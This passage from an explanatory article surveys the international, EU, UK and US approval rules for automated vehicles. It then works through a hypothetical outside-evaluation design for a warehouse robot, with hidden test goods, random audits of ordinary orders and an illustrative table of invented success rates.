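The forum adopted two texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, as European countries and Japan do. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that it starts in January 2027, while WAM reported a start about a month after adoption. January fits the usual six-month wait for such regulations. The other text, a global technical regulation, is open to countries such as the United States that don't use that system. It takes effect in a country only once that country writes its own rules, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). How to apply both texts was still under discussion late in the year, with a working group due to meet in The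 Hague in December.

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with tests, checks on simulators and reports from vehicles in service. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended them in March 2026. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents, but the government does not plan to have the full system working until 2027.

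The United States emphasizes what happens after release more. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA relies on mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls. This avoids products designed to pass an approval test, but regulators tend to find faults such as the school-bus error after the cars are on the road.

No comparable international scheme appears to exist for general-purpose robots. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers robots and requires outside assessment of some safety functions that use machine learning. Its requirements are about safety, so they don't cover whether a robot can do the housework its maker advertises.

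### A worked design for a warehouse robot

Suppose a company is training a robot to pick goods from shelves. The fast score comes from a simulator, which runs millions of attempts with goods the developer has scanned. The release score has to come from somewhere the developer can't practise. Before selling the robot widely, the company therefore agrees to three checks by an outside team:

1. The team runs 400 real trials with the familiar goods.
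2. It runs another 400 with new goods, drawn at random from customers' stock and hidden from the developer.
3. During a small supervised pilot, it picks 400 ordinary orders at random afterwards and checks them on video. Neither the robot nor the warehouse staff know in advance which orders these will be.

RoboDojo's testers took 67 seconds per trial. At that rate, one robot would finish the 800 trials in about 15 hours. The table shows invented results.

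| Measurement | Success rate | Drop from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, familiar goods | 98% | |
| Real robot, familiar goods | 95% | 3 points |
| Real robot, new goods | 87% | 8 points |
| Ordinary orders | 86% | 1 point |

The robot loses 12 points between the simulator and ordinary work, and the intermediate measurements show where the losses occur. A large drop between the first two lines would suggest that the policy exploits errors in the simulator. A large drop between the next two would suggest that the developer has tuned the robot to familiar goods. If the robot did much worse on ordinary orders than in trials with similar goods, it might be behaving differently when tested, or the testers might be arranging the shelves more neatly than the staff do.

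The company and the outside team set two thresholds in advance. The robot must succeed with at least 85% of new goods, and a drop of more than five points in its success rate at any stage triggers an investigation. If the true success rate were 90% with both familiar and new goods, a drop that large would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred comparisons. If the true rates were 95% with familiar goods and 87% with new ones, a drop that large would appear about 93% of the time.

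Here the robot clears the 85% requirement, but the eight-point fall delays its wider release. The investigators would start by scanning the new goods the robot dropped and trying them in the simulator. If the simulated robot drops them too, the developer needs to train on more varied goods. If it holds them firmly, the simulator is also wrong about something, perhaps how shiny plastic wrapping slides. Either way, the developer has seen those goods, so the team has to draw a new hidden set for the next version. To make each set last longer, the team gives the developer only the success rates unless an investigation begins, and doesn't accept a new version every week.

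This design measures ordinary failures, but a few hundred trials can't rule out rare accidents. Any unplanned contact with a person should therefore trigger an investigation, whatever the success rates.

A robotaxi company could use the same comparisons. It would train its driving software in a closed-loop simulator, test it on a track with some of the same scenes and some hidden ones, and then check a random sample of ordinary trips for faults such as rolling through a stop sign. Within weeks, the company could detect a gap in common faults, but not in deaths.
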